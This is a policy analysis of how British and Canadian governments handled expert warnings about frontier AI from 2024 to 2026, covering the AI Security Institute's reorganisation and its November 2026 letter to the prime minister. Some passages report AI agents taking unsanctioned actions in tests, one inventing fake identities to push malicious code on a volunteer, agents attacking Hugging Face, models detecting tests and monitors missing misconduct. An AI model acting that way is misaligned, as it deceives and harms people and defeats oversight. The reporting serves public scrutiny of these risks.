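Donald Trump's return to the White House then made it diplomatically awkward for Britain to regulate American AI companies. Keir Starmer had also just adopted an action plan that treated AI mainly as a source of growth. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay close to the Trump administration. The government later dropped the short bill for a broader one, which Chambers, a legal publisher, expected in May 2026 at the earliest. The broader bill was also meant to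 cover copyright, so ministers had to settle a bitter dispute between AI companies and artists before they could introduce the safety rules.

Kyle left the job in September 2025 amid mounting criticism of the missing law, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. In December a member of parliament pressed his successor's team for a timetable and asked whether the bill would require companies to have frontier models evaluated before release (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained 37 bills but no plan for further regulation of AI (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*). One of the bills would instead temporarily relax existing rules so that companies could try out new products, including AI. Starmer was by then facing his sternest political test, according to Jones (2026) in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy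 agenda, but no AI bill*.

Ministers had heard the warning throughout this period. Kyle had proposed the testing duty himself, and had called losing control of AI catastrophic. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told the House of Lords that the government had set up the institute to provide this kind of evidence, and that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). Starmer was prime minister for the whole of the delay, so a change of leader cannot explain it either. His government had come to care more about growth and its relationship with Washington.

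### From Safety to Security

The institute changed its name during this delay, on 14 February 2025. Kyle said that "AI Security Institute" reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that its work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with excluding bias unless the institute had already been doing very little on it.

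The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was worried that the government had explicitly excluded bias, a harm that already affects people. Other critics thought the government wanted to please Trump. Three days before the announcement, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration at the AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had dismissed worries about safety.

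The new name could also have encouraged officials to change how they presented warnings. "Security" suggests a threat from people who misuse AI, but a misaligned system can cause harm without being misused. An official writing for a minister who has just chosen that word therefore has a reason to lead with hacking rather than misalignment.

The institute's later work suggests that this happened less than critics might have feared. It kept its research on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with partners from several countries. The critics were right about bias, which ministers openly and deliberately dropped as a research topic. They had less reason to think that the institute would stop studying the risks that had worried Sunak. If the new name was a gesture to Washington, it may even have protected that research while the American government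 disliked the word "safety".

### Compulsory testing and the change of prime minister

In April 2026 the institute showed that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, soon told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). So one of the institute's most important results reached the responsible minister within weeks. But the institute could test the model only because Anthropic had agreed.

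The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that ministers under Starmer had explored making such tests compulsory before release, but that the work then lapsed. Narayan gave some indication of the thinking on 8 July, when, as junior minister, he told parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He added that the institute already had early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026)). Starmer left office less than two weeks later.

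In early August Narayan, now attending cabinet, told Reuters that he would look at regulation if it seemed likely to help. ITPro's *Reports* quotes him as not wanting to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". His position had hardly changed in a month, despite the change of prime minister.

The idea of compulsory testing was probably not filtered out before it reached ministers. Ministers had asked for the work, and one of those most closely involved in AI policy kept the brief. The convention that withholds a previous government's papers from its successor applies only when the governing party changes, so officials could have shown Burnham everything that Starmer had seen. The idea could still have been filtered out if nobody told Burnham that the work was under way, but there is no public sign of that.

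There was no law for the work to feed into because the government's priorities had changed. The King's Speech in May had set out the government's bills for the whole session, and none was on AI. Even if Starmer had stayed, compulsory testing would probably have had to go into another bill or wait another year.

The change of leader best explains the timing of the lapse. Burnham abolished the department responsible for AI policy as soon as he took office, and some of its staff still did not know in September where they would work. This is a judgement based on the sequence of events, and a dated paper showing that ministers had dropped the idea in June would overturn it. The disruption probably contributed more to the lapse than Burnham's own views, because his government was considering new powers again within weeks.

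Meanwhile, the government gave very mixed signals. On 8 September it refused to support a bill from Alex Sobel, a member of parliament, to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. Later that month, Narayan responded to warnings of human extinction by urging countries to strengthen and build defences, according to Ahmed (2026), *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*.

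At the Labour conference, Narayan said that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the legal claim to John Buyers, an AI lawyer, who thought Narayan was overstating it. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but does not break a ban.

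More seriously, Narayan's argument concerns only models built in Britain. The incidents that had alarmed people that summer involved American models, and a British copyright rule would not stop an American model from attacking a British hospital. Narayan had clearly heard the warnings about superintelligence, since he was answering them. Whether officials had supplied the legal point or he had improvised it, he seems to have wanted a reason not to legislate.

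Yet in October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through parliament. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). It would not necessarily make companies wait for a test before releasing a model, so it may be weaker than what Kyle promised in 2024. The clause remained a proposal at the end of the month, and in November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in British policy.

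The Trump administration had just shown why voluntary access might not be enough, by asking American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release. It had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If the request had stood, the institute could have lost the early access that Narayan had cited in July as one of the strengths of the voluntary system. A British law would help only partly, because a company with contrary instructions from Washington might release its model late in Britain, or not at all. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

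### The break-up of the technology department

Concern about AI risk does not seem to have caused the reorganisation. In 2024 Starmer's government moved the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, from the Cabinet Office to the technology department. Ben Johnson, a former adviser there, said that officials at the centre had always been annoyed by the move. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* reported that the idea of abolishing the department began inside the Cabinet Office and that Burnham's team then approved it. Neither Downing Street nor the department would comment.

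Burnham announced the reorganisation in his first days as prime minister. On 22 July 2026 the government set out the new responsibilities in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The government created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet to combine Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and cabinet. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The new office would also contain an AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI.

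Two days later the government named Patrick Vallance as the taskforce's chair. Stanciuc reported that he had just stepped down as science minister for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says that Narayan will lead the taskforce, which reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary (Britain's most senior civil servant), while Vallance reports directly to Burnham. But on 10 August Civil Service World reported that Ollie Ilott, who had run AI policy in the old department, would lead it. Presumably Narayan provides the political direction and Ilott manages the staff, but an official with an urgent warning would have to work out whether to tell Vallance, Narayan or Ilott first.

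Narayan became AI minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department (Government Technology, *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*). He attends cabinet but is not a full member. The remaining functions took longer to allocate. Most of the divisions in the table below come from a September letter from three ministers (described in Koopman 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

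| Function | New home | Ministers |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, the AI Security Institute and AI in the civil service | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Louise Haigh and Kanishka Narayan |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure; semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics; science policy | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Jonathan Reynolds and Kanishka Narayan |
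| Cyber security, online safety, digital skills, broadband and the Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Lisa Nandy |
| AI Economics Institute | Shared by the prime minister's office and the Treasury | Shared |

### Closer to the prime minister

Under Starmer, a warning from the institute would normally have gone through the technology department and its secretary of state before reaching the prime minister, unless Jade Leung took it to him herself. Since July the institute has been part of the prime minister's office. Its minister hears cabinet discussions, and the chair of the taskforce can see Burnham without asking another minister. Vallance was chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, so he knows how scientific advice goes wrong in Downing Street, although his field is medicine.

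Thomas, in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, supports a stronger centre for related reasons. He thinks Downing Street had too few resources and a bunker mentality that made it too closed to outside experts. But he also wants the centre to do only what nobody else can do and to delegate the rest. A laboratory with more than a hundred technical staff doesn't obviously pass that test. The prime minister needs its findings, but the laboratory could be in another department as long as somebody near him could understand them.

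In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop calls the break-up a mistake. She argues that the technology department could consider AI as a whole, while the new minister's responsibilities are split between two departments, neither of which has the Government Digital Service. Such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and the technology department had only recently recovered from the disruption of being set up. Thomas and Dunlop, who both write for the Institute for Government, disagree less than their headlines suggest, because Thomas mainly discusses the prime minister's office and Dunlop the departments that have to carry out its decisions.

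The reorganisation caused disruption. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) reported that a consultant who works closely with the government did not expect to get anything done before September or October. On 6 August, Markson (2026) reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was asking ministers to confirm a list, already published in the press, of where teams would go. Her committee had some evidence for its fears, having found that moving the Government Digital Service in 2024 caused operational delays, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*.

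More than seven weeks after the announcement, the government still had not assigned a small number of policy areas to a department. It expected to do so by the end of September (MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026)).

On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete, the institute's new director, that the institute had left a request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members of parliament would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told him that the committee needed the evidence to finish an inquiry. The letter does not give the reason for the delay, but the institute changed both its department and its director during those weeks.

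Its technical work continued, however. The institute had moved as a unit, which spared its researchers much of the confusion that affected their former colleagues. The tests in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations took place between 25 and 28 July, in the week after the break-up. According to eWeek, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project, but failed. The institute had made its findings public by 6 August.

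The reorganisation probably made it easier for warnings about frontier AI to reach the prime minister, but harder to respond in ways that need several departments, such as compulsory testing. The officials who test models now work for Burnham, but cyber security policy went to Nandy's department. The clause that would let the government test AI companies is in a cyber security bill, so two departments may have to agree on how to use the power.

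Ball writes that Sunak created his department to bring science and technology to cabinet without another department's priorities getting in the way. The new arrangement could bring that problem back. The government told the taskforce to improve public services and produce growth, and its announcement said almost nothing about risk except that the institute would move. A team with that job may treat a warning about misalignment as an obstacle to getting hospitals to use AI. But the 2023 taskforce also started with a remit to build and use AI, and it turned to safety once Hogarth was in charge. Vallance could do the same if Burnham wanted him to.

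Much therefore depended on who was briefing Burnham. The plan published in July included an AI adviser to the prime minister, but Leung's departure had left that post empty.

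## The AI Security Institute's letter to the prime minister, November 2026

With that post empty, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed Burnham themselves in a four-page letter dated Sunday 29 November 2026. The next day Burnham cited it to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of House of Commons committees question the prime minister, and had it published that afternoon. Outsiders could compare the advice a prime minister received with his response almost at once, instead of waiting 20 years for the papers to be released.

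### The evidence

The directors warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times quotes them. Much of their evidence came from the companies. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, OpenAI reports that its researchers direct almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reports that AI leads 26% of its research and development with people only supervising, up from less than 1% in February. The post also lists METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

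The companies' figures measure activity better than progress. An agent can spend six days on an experiment that yields no new knowledge, and Anthropic decides what counts as leading a project. OpenAI's results are also more mixed than the blog suggests. According to the blog, agents complete nearly half of OpenAI's multi-hour research tasks without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts this at 46% but adds that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). OpenAI still considers humans "central to AI development".

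AISI had also measured the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone, and found that it was doubling every eight months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Tasks become about 2.8 times longer in a year if their length doubles every eight months (2^(12/8)), and about 5.3 times longer if it doubles every five (2^(12/5)). Progress on research tasks may follow a different curve, because success at a hacking task is easy to check.

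The directors also told Burnham that current safety methods have serious limitations. According to ai-monitor, people can review only a small part of what AI agents do inside the companies, models often detect when somebody is testing them, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems miss some misconduct. OpenAI learned of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

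One point ai-monitor takes from the letter is that companies use their strongest models internally for months, partly to develop the next ones, before a government tester or the public sees them. This is a problem for anyone who favours compulsory testing before release, because a law that applied only at release would not cover those months. To be useful against recursive self-improvement, testing would have to start when a company first uses a model in its own research.

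On the day Burnham testified, the AI Security Institute also published *Technical primer*, an introduction to the subject. According to the primer, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and progress could slow down as well as speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable", though the company thinks it could arrive before most institutions are ready for it.

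### What happened to "highly uncertain"

Burnham read the letter's main conclusion aloud to the committee. The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They presented this as a possibility rather than a prediction, and had little confidence even in that judgement.

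The table compares that sentence with the Downing Street press release and four news reports. The reports include *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, and Fischer-Nielsen's *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (2026), from the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten.

| Version | Wording | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham's testimony | The full sentence | All of it |
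| Press release from the Prime Minister's Office | "It looks like we could be approaching" a tipping point; in Burnham's own statement, the world "is approaching" one | "Could" in the summary, none in the statement |
| The Straits Times (Reuters) | Full sentence in the text; AI "could outpace human control" in the headline | All in the text, "could" in the headline |
| ABC News (Associated Press) | The institute "believes, though is not certain" | A weaker version |
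| Woollacott | AI "could soon operate without human control" in the headline | "Could", but with "soon" added |
| Fischer-Nielsen | The people behind AI risk losing control (translated from the introduction) | "Risk" |

The Associated Press changed the sentence least, but its wording, "not certain", also describes somebody who is 95% sure, so its readers would think the directors much more confident than they were. Headline writers had little room, and while two of the four headlines kept "could", none kept the second qualification. The institute's own phrase doesn't give a probability either.

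The press release also blurred the definition of recursive self-improvement. In his statement, Burnham described it as systems that build themselves "without human control", whereas the AI Security Institute defines it as AI research that needs no human intervention. A company might automate all of the work and still be able to stop it. Experts disagree about whether it could, but Burnham's definition assumes that it could not. The summary higher up in the release is more careful, because it separates the lack of human involvement from the possible lack of control.

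Some reports of his remarks about the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions also left out his caution. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he said only that the signs so far pointed to AI tools. ABC News reported that he had disclosed an attack "enabled using AI tools", and Woollacott called it "AI-fuelled".

The directors' caveat reached Burnham intact through all five filters that can weaken a warning on its way to a minister, and he repeated it in public. British ministers had left out the caveat in the Southwood report on BSE. The directors' caveat disappeared later, on its way to the public, but this could still affect policy. Burnham needs other governments to agree with him, and most of their ministers will have seen a headline before they see the letter, if they ever do. A sceptical foreign minister who later finds "highly uncertain" in the original might conclude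 that Britain had exaggerated.

### What Burnham announced

Burnham said he would set up and chair a cabinet committee on AI to pursue the technology's benefits and manage its dangers. The July reorganisation had divided AI policy among several departments, so a committee whose decisions bind them all could be useful. Its value will depend on how often it meets and whether Burnham continues to attend.

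He also called for urgent international agreement on four principles, which his office calls guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

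Given what the directors had just told Burnham about present safety methods, nobody yet knows how to guarantee what the first principle requires. A government could treat the principle as a goal for research, or as a reason to stop companies building much more capable systems until better methods exist. Burnham did not choose between these policies.

The second and third principles were tested within the week. On 4 December, White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told the Commons business committee that the company would not provide the evidence it had redacted from METR's report (White 2026). She accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Anthropic could reply that it had met the third principle by giving METR access. If that is right, the principle leaves parliament dependent on an expert whose full evidence it cannot read.

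Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He admitted that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act. If the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone kept doubling in length every five months, they would be more than five times as long by that summit.

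Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, for the think tank Chatham House, that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China. Neither will be easy to persuade. Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority, and wrote in September that the only guardrails AI needs are a strong and smart president. An agreement without the United States would exclude the country where most leading developers are based.

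### What he did not announce

Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, which they can still decline. He did not commit to legislation on frontier AI. The press release has two short paragraphs on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but neither mentions the clause proposed in October that would let the government inspect AI companies.

Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objected that "principles are not laws". He pointed out that the government had refused only weeks earlier to commit to an AI bill or regulator, although Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, thinks the case for that promise is stronger now than in 2024, when it relied heavily on what AI might one day be able to do. In his view, AI now has those capabilities. If he is right,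 the government's commitment to binding rules weakened as the evidence for them improved, and more briefing would be unlikely to reverse that.

Some of the pressure for a law now comes from the industry. In the week of Burnham's testimony, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Such a limit could also benefit a company that is already ahead. Still, it is odd for a developer to be asking for a law on a danger that the prime minister has called urgent without promising to legislate.

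Burnham has a reasonable defence. A British law would have limited power over research inside American companies, so an international agreement would achieve more if he could get one. A bill announced the day after a four-page letter would probably also have been a bad one. He has not ruled out legislation, and nobody can yet say that he considered this warning and decided not to act on it.

Burnham's plans for cyberattacks were much firmer than his response to loss of control, which consisted of a committee, some principles and a summit a year away. He ordered an urgent investigation into the attack on the pensions department, a review of its lessons for the rest of government and a rapid check of every department's defences. His office promised a national cyber plan for 9 December. The cyber bill, which was already before parliament, will require organisations that run essential services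 to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that neglect security.

Craft and Howlett's theory predicts that difference, because an attack that has just taken public services offline calls for immediate advice and loss of control does not. But a simpler explanation is that governments have decades of practice at responding to cyberattacks, while no government has ever had to prevent AI systems from escaping human control.

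### Did the letter change his mind?

Burnham once said that he had to be persuaded to have an AI minister in the cabinet, and Khan describes his November statement as a major shift in tone. The letter is unlikely to have caused this shift, because Burnham had already phoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. He asked them what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do. His office attributed his view to conversations with both AISI and the company heads "over recent days".

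The announcements also look too well prepared to have been put together overnight. By Monday afternoon Burnham had a cabinet committee, a set of principles, a named agreement for the G20 and a publication date for the cyber plan, and the institute had its primer ready. The letter more likely put into writing what the institute's directors had already told him, partly so that he could show it to parliament and the public.

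Other factors were pushing Burnham in the same direction. The attack on the pensions department had forced some of its services offline the week before. According to figures Burnham gave the committee, Britain had more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, although some of the rise may be due to closer checking for signs of AI. METR had published its assessment of Anthropic, and the business committee had written to the company about it on 27 November. The government already wanted to lead on AI regulation, as Breese reported in October, and it needed items for the agenda of its G20 presidency. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how fast the issue had grown in importance since July.

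The institute's move into the Cabinet Office probably helped too, but being close to the prime minister was evidently not enough on its own. The institute was already there in August, when it disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during its tests, and Burnham made no comparable announcement then.

The best evidence for the institute's influence is what the response focused on. The cyberattack can explain the reviews of government computer systems, but not why Burnham spent so much of his testimony on recursive self-improvement. Somebody had convinced him that it mattered. That could have been the directors, in the letter or in conversation, but it could also have been Amodei or Hassabis on the phone.

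Researchers can't separate these influences from a single case, because nobody can observe what Burnham would have announced on 30 November without the letter. If drafts of the G20 plan exist from before that weekend, they would show that he didn't need the letter. Otherwise, researchers will have to wait until AISI has sent prime ministers several similarly serious warnings, some during a crisis and some in a quiet week, and compare what happened to each.

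## Canada: from the failed AI bill to a dedicated minister

Canada's government proposed a general law on AI two years before Labour promised one in Britain. François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament never passed it. Canada now has an AI minister and a safety institute, and its prime minister wants an international body to test models before release, but Canada does not itself require such tests.

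### A bill older than ChatGPT

Officials in the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), drafted the act, and Champagne put it into Bill C-27 after two privacy acts. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but the bill left that term to be defined in later regulations. It defined harm as physical, psychological or economic harm to individuals, or damage to property. A danger to society as a whole, such as loss of control over AI systems, did not clearly fit this definition. An ISED official would have helped enforce the act, so the department that promotes the AI industry would also have helped police it.

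The government had consulted the public about privacy for years and had tabled a privacy bill in 2020, but it held no public consultation on the AI act before tabling it. Champagne later told parliament that the government had held more than 300 meetings about Bill C-27 since tabling it, most of them with businesses. By then it was late for outsiders to debate the law's purpose, though they could still argue over its clauses.

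The proposed text changed most in autumn 2023, when Champagne sent amendments to the House of Commons industry committee. The amendments listed seven kinds of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for developers of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Scientists had asked for similar changes, but they were probably not the only influence. The European Union was writing similar rules, companies wanted to know which of their products the bill would cover, and ChatGPT had made the bill's lack of rules for general-purpose systems obvious.

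Yoshua Bengio gave evidence to the committee in February 2024, after Champagne proposed those amendments. He urged parliament to pass the law quickly and wanted the most powerful systems registered without waiting for detailed regulations. He also asked that the law count threats to national security as high-impact and require developers to show their systems are safe before releasing them. His proposals dealt with catastrophic risk much more directly than the bill did.

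The committee had not reached the AI act when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had parliament prorogued, which ended every government bill that had not passed. The right politicians had heard Bengio's warning in his own words, and they neither acted on it nor rejected it. Tying the AI act to two contentious privacy acts probably did more damage than any filtering inside the department, because the committee had to get through the privacy acts first.

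### A minister without his own department

Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025, and in May he made Evan Solomon, a former journalist, Canada's first AI minister. Solomon is also responsible for the federal economic development agency for southern Ontario. ISED serves both Solomon and Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, so its senior officials have two ministers to brief. Solomon chooses his own political staff and can consult the specialists directly, as he did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

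Soon after his appointment, Solomon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and should make sure that its economy benefited from AI. He had clearly heard warnings about AI, so the main obstacle to a new AI act, at least at first, was that he did not want one.

It is harder to establish what officials told Solomon in private, because the note that ISED wrote in 2025 to help him answer questions in parliament is a poor guide. However, Canada's Access to Information Act requires the government to publish each month the titles of the briefing notes that reach a minister's office. The government also has 120 days to publish the binder it prepares for a new minister or for a minister's appearance before a committee. Solomon's first binder was therefore due by 10 September 2025, and the binder for his February 2026 committee appearance was due by 5 June 2026.

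Those binders are the best place to look for what officials said about loss of control, although the government can black out policy advice and leaves out cabinet secrets. The notes' titles can show only that one on frontier AI reached the office in a particular month.

### A growing number of advisers

Canada has been quicker to set up AI advisory bodies than to pass AI laws. The table covers the four bodies that ISED lists on its website.

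| Body | Set up | Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence | 2019 | Building Canada's strengths in AI and spreading the economic benefits | Continues |
| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | March 2025 | Risks from developing and deploying AI | Continues |
| AI Strategy Task Force | September 2025 | Recommendations for the national strategy | Finished after the strategy came out in June 2026 |
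| Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence | October 2026 | Development of the strategy, including safety | New |

The Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group has the mandate closest to AI safety. Champagne announced it on 6 March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), but he left the AI job about a week later. The same announcement welcomed six new signatories to a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. The code was most of what remained of the government's plans for regulating those companies.

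Solomon relied on a different group, the 28-member task force, to prepare his strategy. The Government of Canada (2025) put three of its members under the theme "Building safe AI systems and public trust in AI". They were Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo; Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the AI developer Cohere; and Taylor Owen, who runs a research centre on media, technology and democracy. The Logic reported that Sam Ramadori, co-president of LawZero, was also on the task force, but he was not in the safety group. LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that Bengio founded to build safer AI, is more concerned about misaligned systems than any other member's organisation.

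The government gave the task force and the public 30 days in October 2025. In an open letter, critics objected to the short deadline and the number of industry members on the task force, and they started a rival consultation, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. Teresa Scassa, a law professor, argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour those with time and resources. Despite the short deadline, the task force's reports did not appear until February 2026, and the strategy, which Solomon had promised for the end of 2025, came out on 4 June 2026.

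More than 11,000 people responded to the public consultation. Officials used AI to help sort the responses, as BetaKit reported, and published a summary that does not show who held which view. This is probably the only practical way to process so much text in a few months, but it preserves technical warnings poorly. A detailed paper on tests for misalignment becomes one mention of "safety" among thousands. More than a third of those who gave their industry worked in technology or cyber security, and 13% were academics, so some respondents must have had relevant knowledge.

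### What the government adopted

The task force's 28 members submitted 32 reports, totalling nearly 350 pages, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*. Owen, in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, focused on citizens' safety, the quality of public information and democratic legitimacy. He thought the government could carry out most of his recommendations by amending two proposed laws, the Online Harms Act and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. Pineau told the government to tackle "negative public sentiment" aggressively, because a backlash could waste its investments. The main themes of the official summary include safety-focused research and risk-based regulation, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

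| Advice | Government's response by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Owen: extend the online harms bill to AI platforms | The strategy promises an online safety law that also protects chatbot users |
| Owen: amend the consumer privacy bill | Solomon has tabled privacy legislation and is setting up a digital regulator |
| Pineau: improve public attitudes to AI | Free AI courses for the public and a certificate for trustworthy AI products |
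| Consultation: safety-focused research | More money for the safety institute and for Bengio's laboratory |
| Consultation: risk-based regulation | New rules on privacy and online harm, but no compulsory testing of frontier models |

Owen did well by this measure, but the previous Liberal government had introduced both bills he wanted to amend, and both had died in January 2025 along with the AI act. Carney's government might have revived them without him, so the match is weak evidence that the task force changed anyone's mind.

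His report also shows how broad the word "safety" is. Deepfakes, chatbots that harm children and the misuse of personal data are serious problems, and a minister who deals with them can truthfully say he followed expert advice on safe AI. But very little of that advice would help with a model that deceives its testers. If Canada's advisers on safety mostly work on online harms, their advice can omit frontier risks without anyone deciding to leave them out.

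In the strategy's three-page chapter on protecting Canadians, the Government of Canada addresses frontier AI by promising to work with the leading companies against "cyber and national security threats" and to fund the safety institute to track emerging risks and evaluate models. The chapter does not mention loss of control, though emerging risks could include it. The government mentions alignment on page 44, in the chapter on helping Canadian companies grow, where it presents LawZero as a national asset whose work could keep AI "aligned with human interests".

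The strategy places hacking well ahead of alignment, which fits Craft and Howlett's theory. Another explanation is that the strategy is partly meant to promote Canada, and LawZero is a Canadian organisation worth promoting.

The strategy's treatment of public fear is a better example of recasting. It reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, then treats low trust, along with low literacy, as a constraint on the use of AI. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from about 12%, and calls trust the "north star" of the strategy. Courses and certificates don't answer the public's fear. Some of those Canadians no doubt know little about AI, but Bengio knows a great deal and shares their worry. A better answer would be for the government to explain how likely it thinks the danger is and what would change its mind.

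Safety gained some prominence while the strategy was being written. In February, Solomon told the ethics committee that its three pillars would be "build, empower and protect", in that order (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). The June version put protection first. In between, Anthropic announced that Mythos was too risky for public release, which may have contributed to the change. Reordering chapters commits a government to nothing, so the extra C$50 million for the safety institute is better evidence that ministers had taken some notice of safety.

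### From the banking crisis to a technology stability board

Carney was a central banker before he was a politician, and he seems to have approached AI risk through finance. In June 2026 a US export ban forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Carney argued that the episode showed the danger of everybody relying on the same few powerful models, and compared it with the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis (The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*). His concern then had little to do with alignment.

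In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, added that he personally put the chance above 10% within ten years. Solomon replied the next day that such warnings were not new and that regulatory and technical solutions existed. CP24's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026) reports that he mentioned privacy legislation, the new regulator, Bengio's research and work with other countries.

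A privacy law would do nothing about the danger Coxon described. Solomon may have been caught by surprise and listed what he had ready. Within two weeks he had a more relevant answer. Carney said in mid-September that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense. Solomon raised the idea with G20 countries on 18 September and with G7 ministers on 22 September, and said the body would evaluate AI models before their release (BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). The next day he said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (Karadeglija's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026)).

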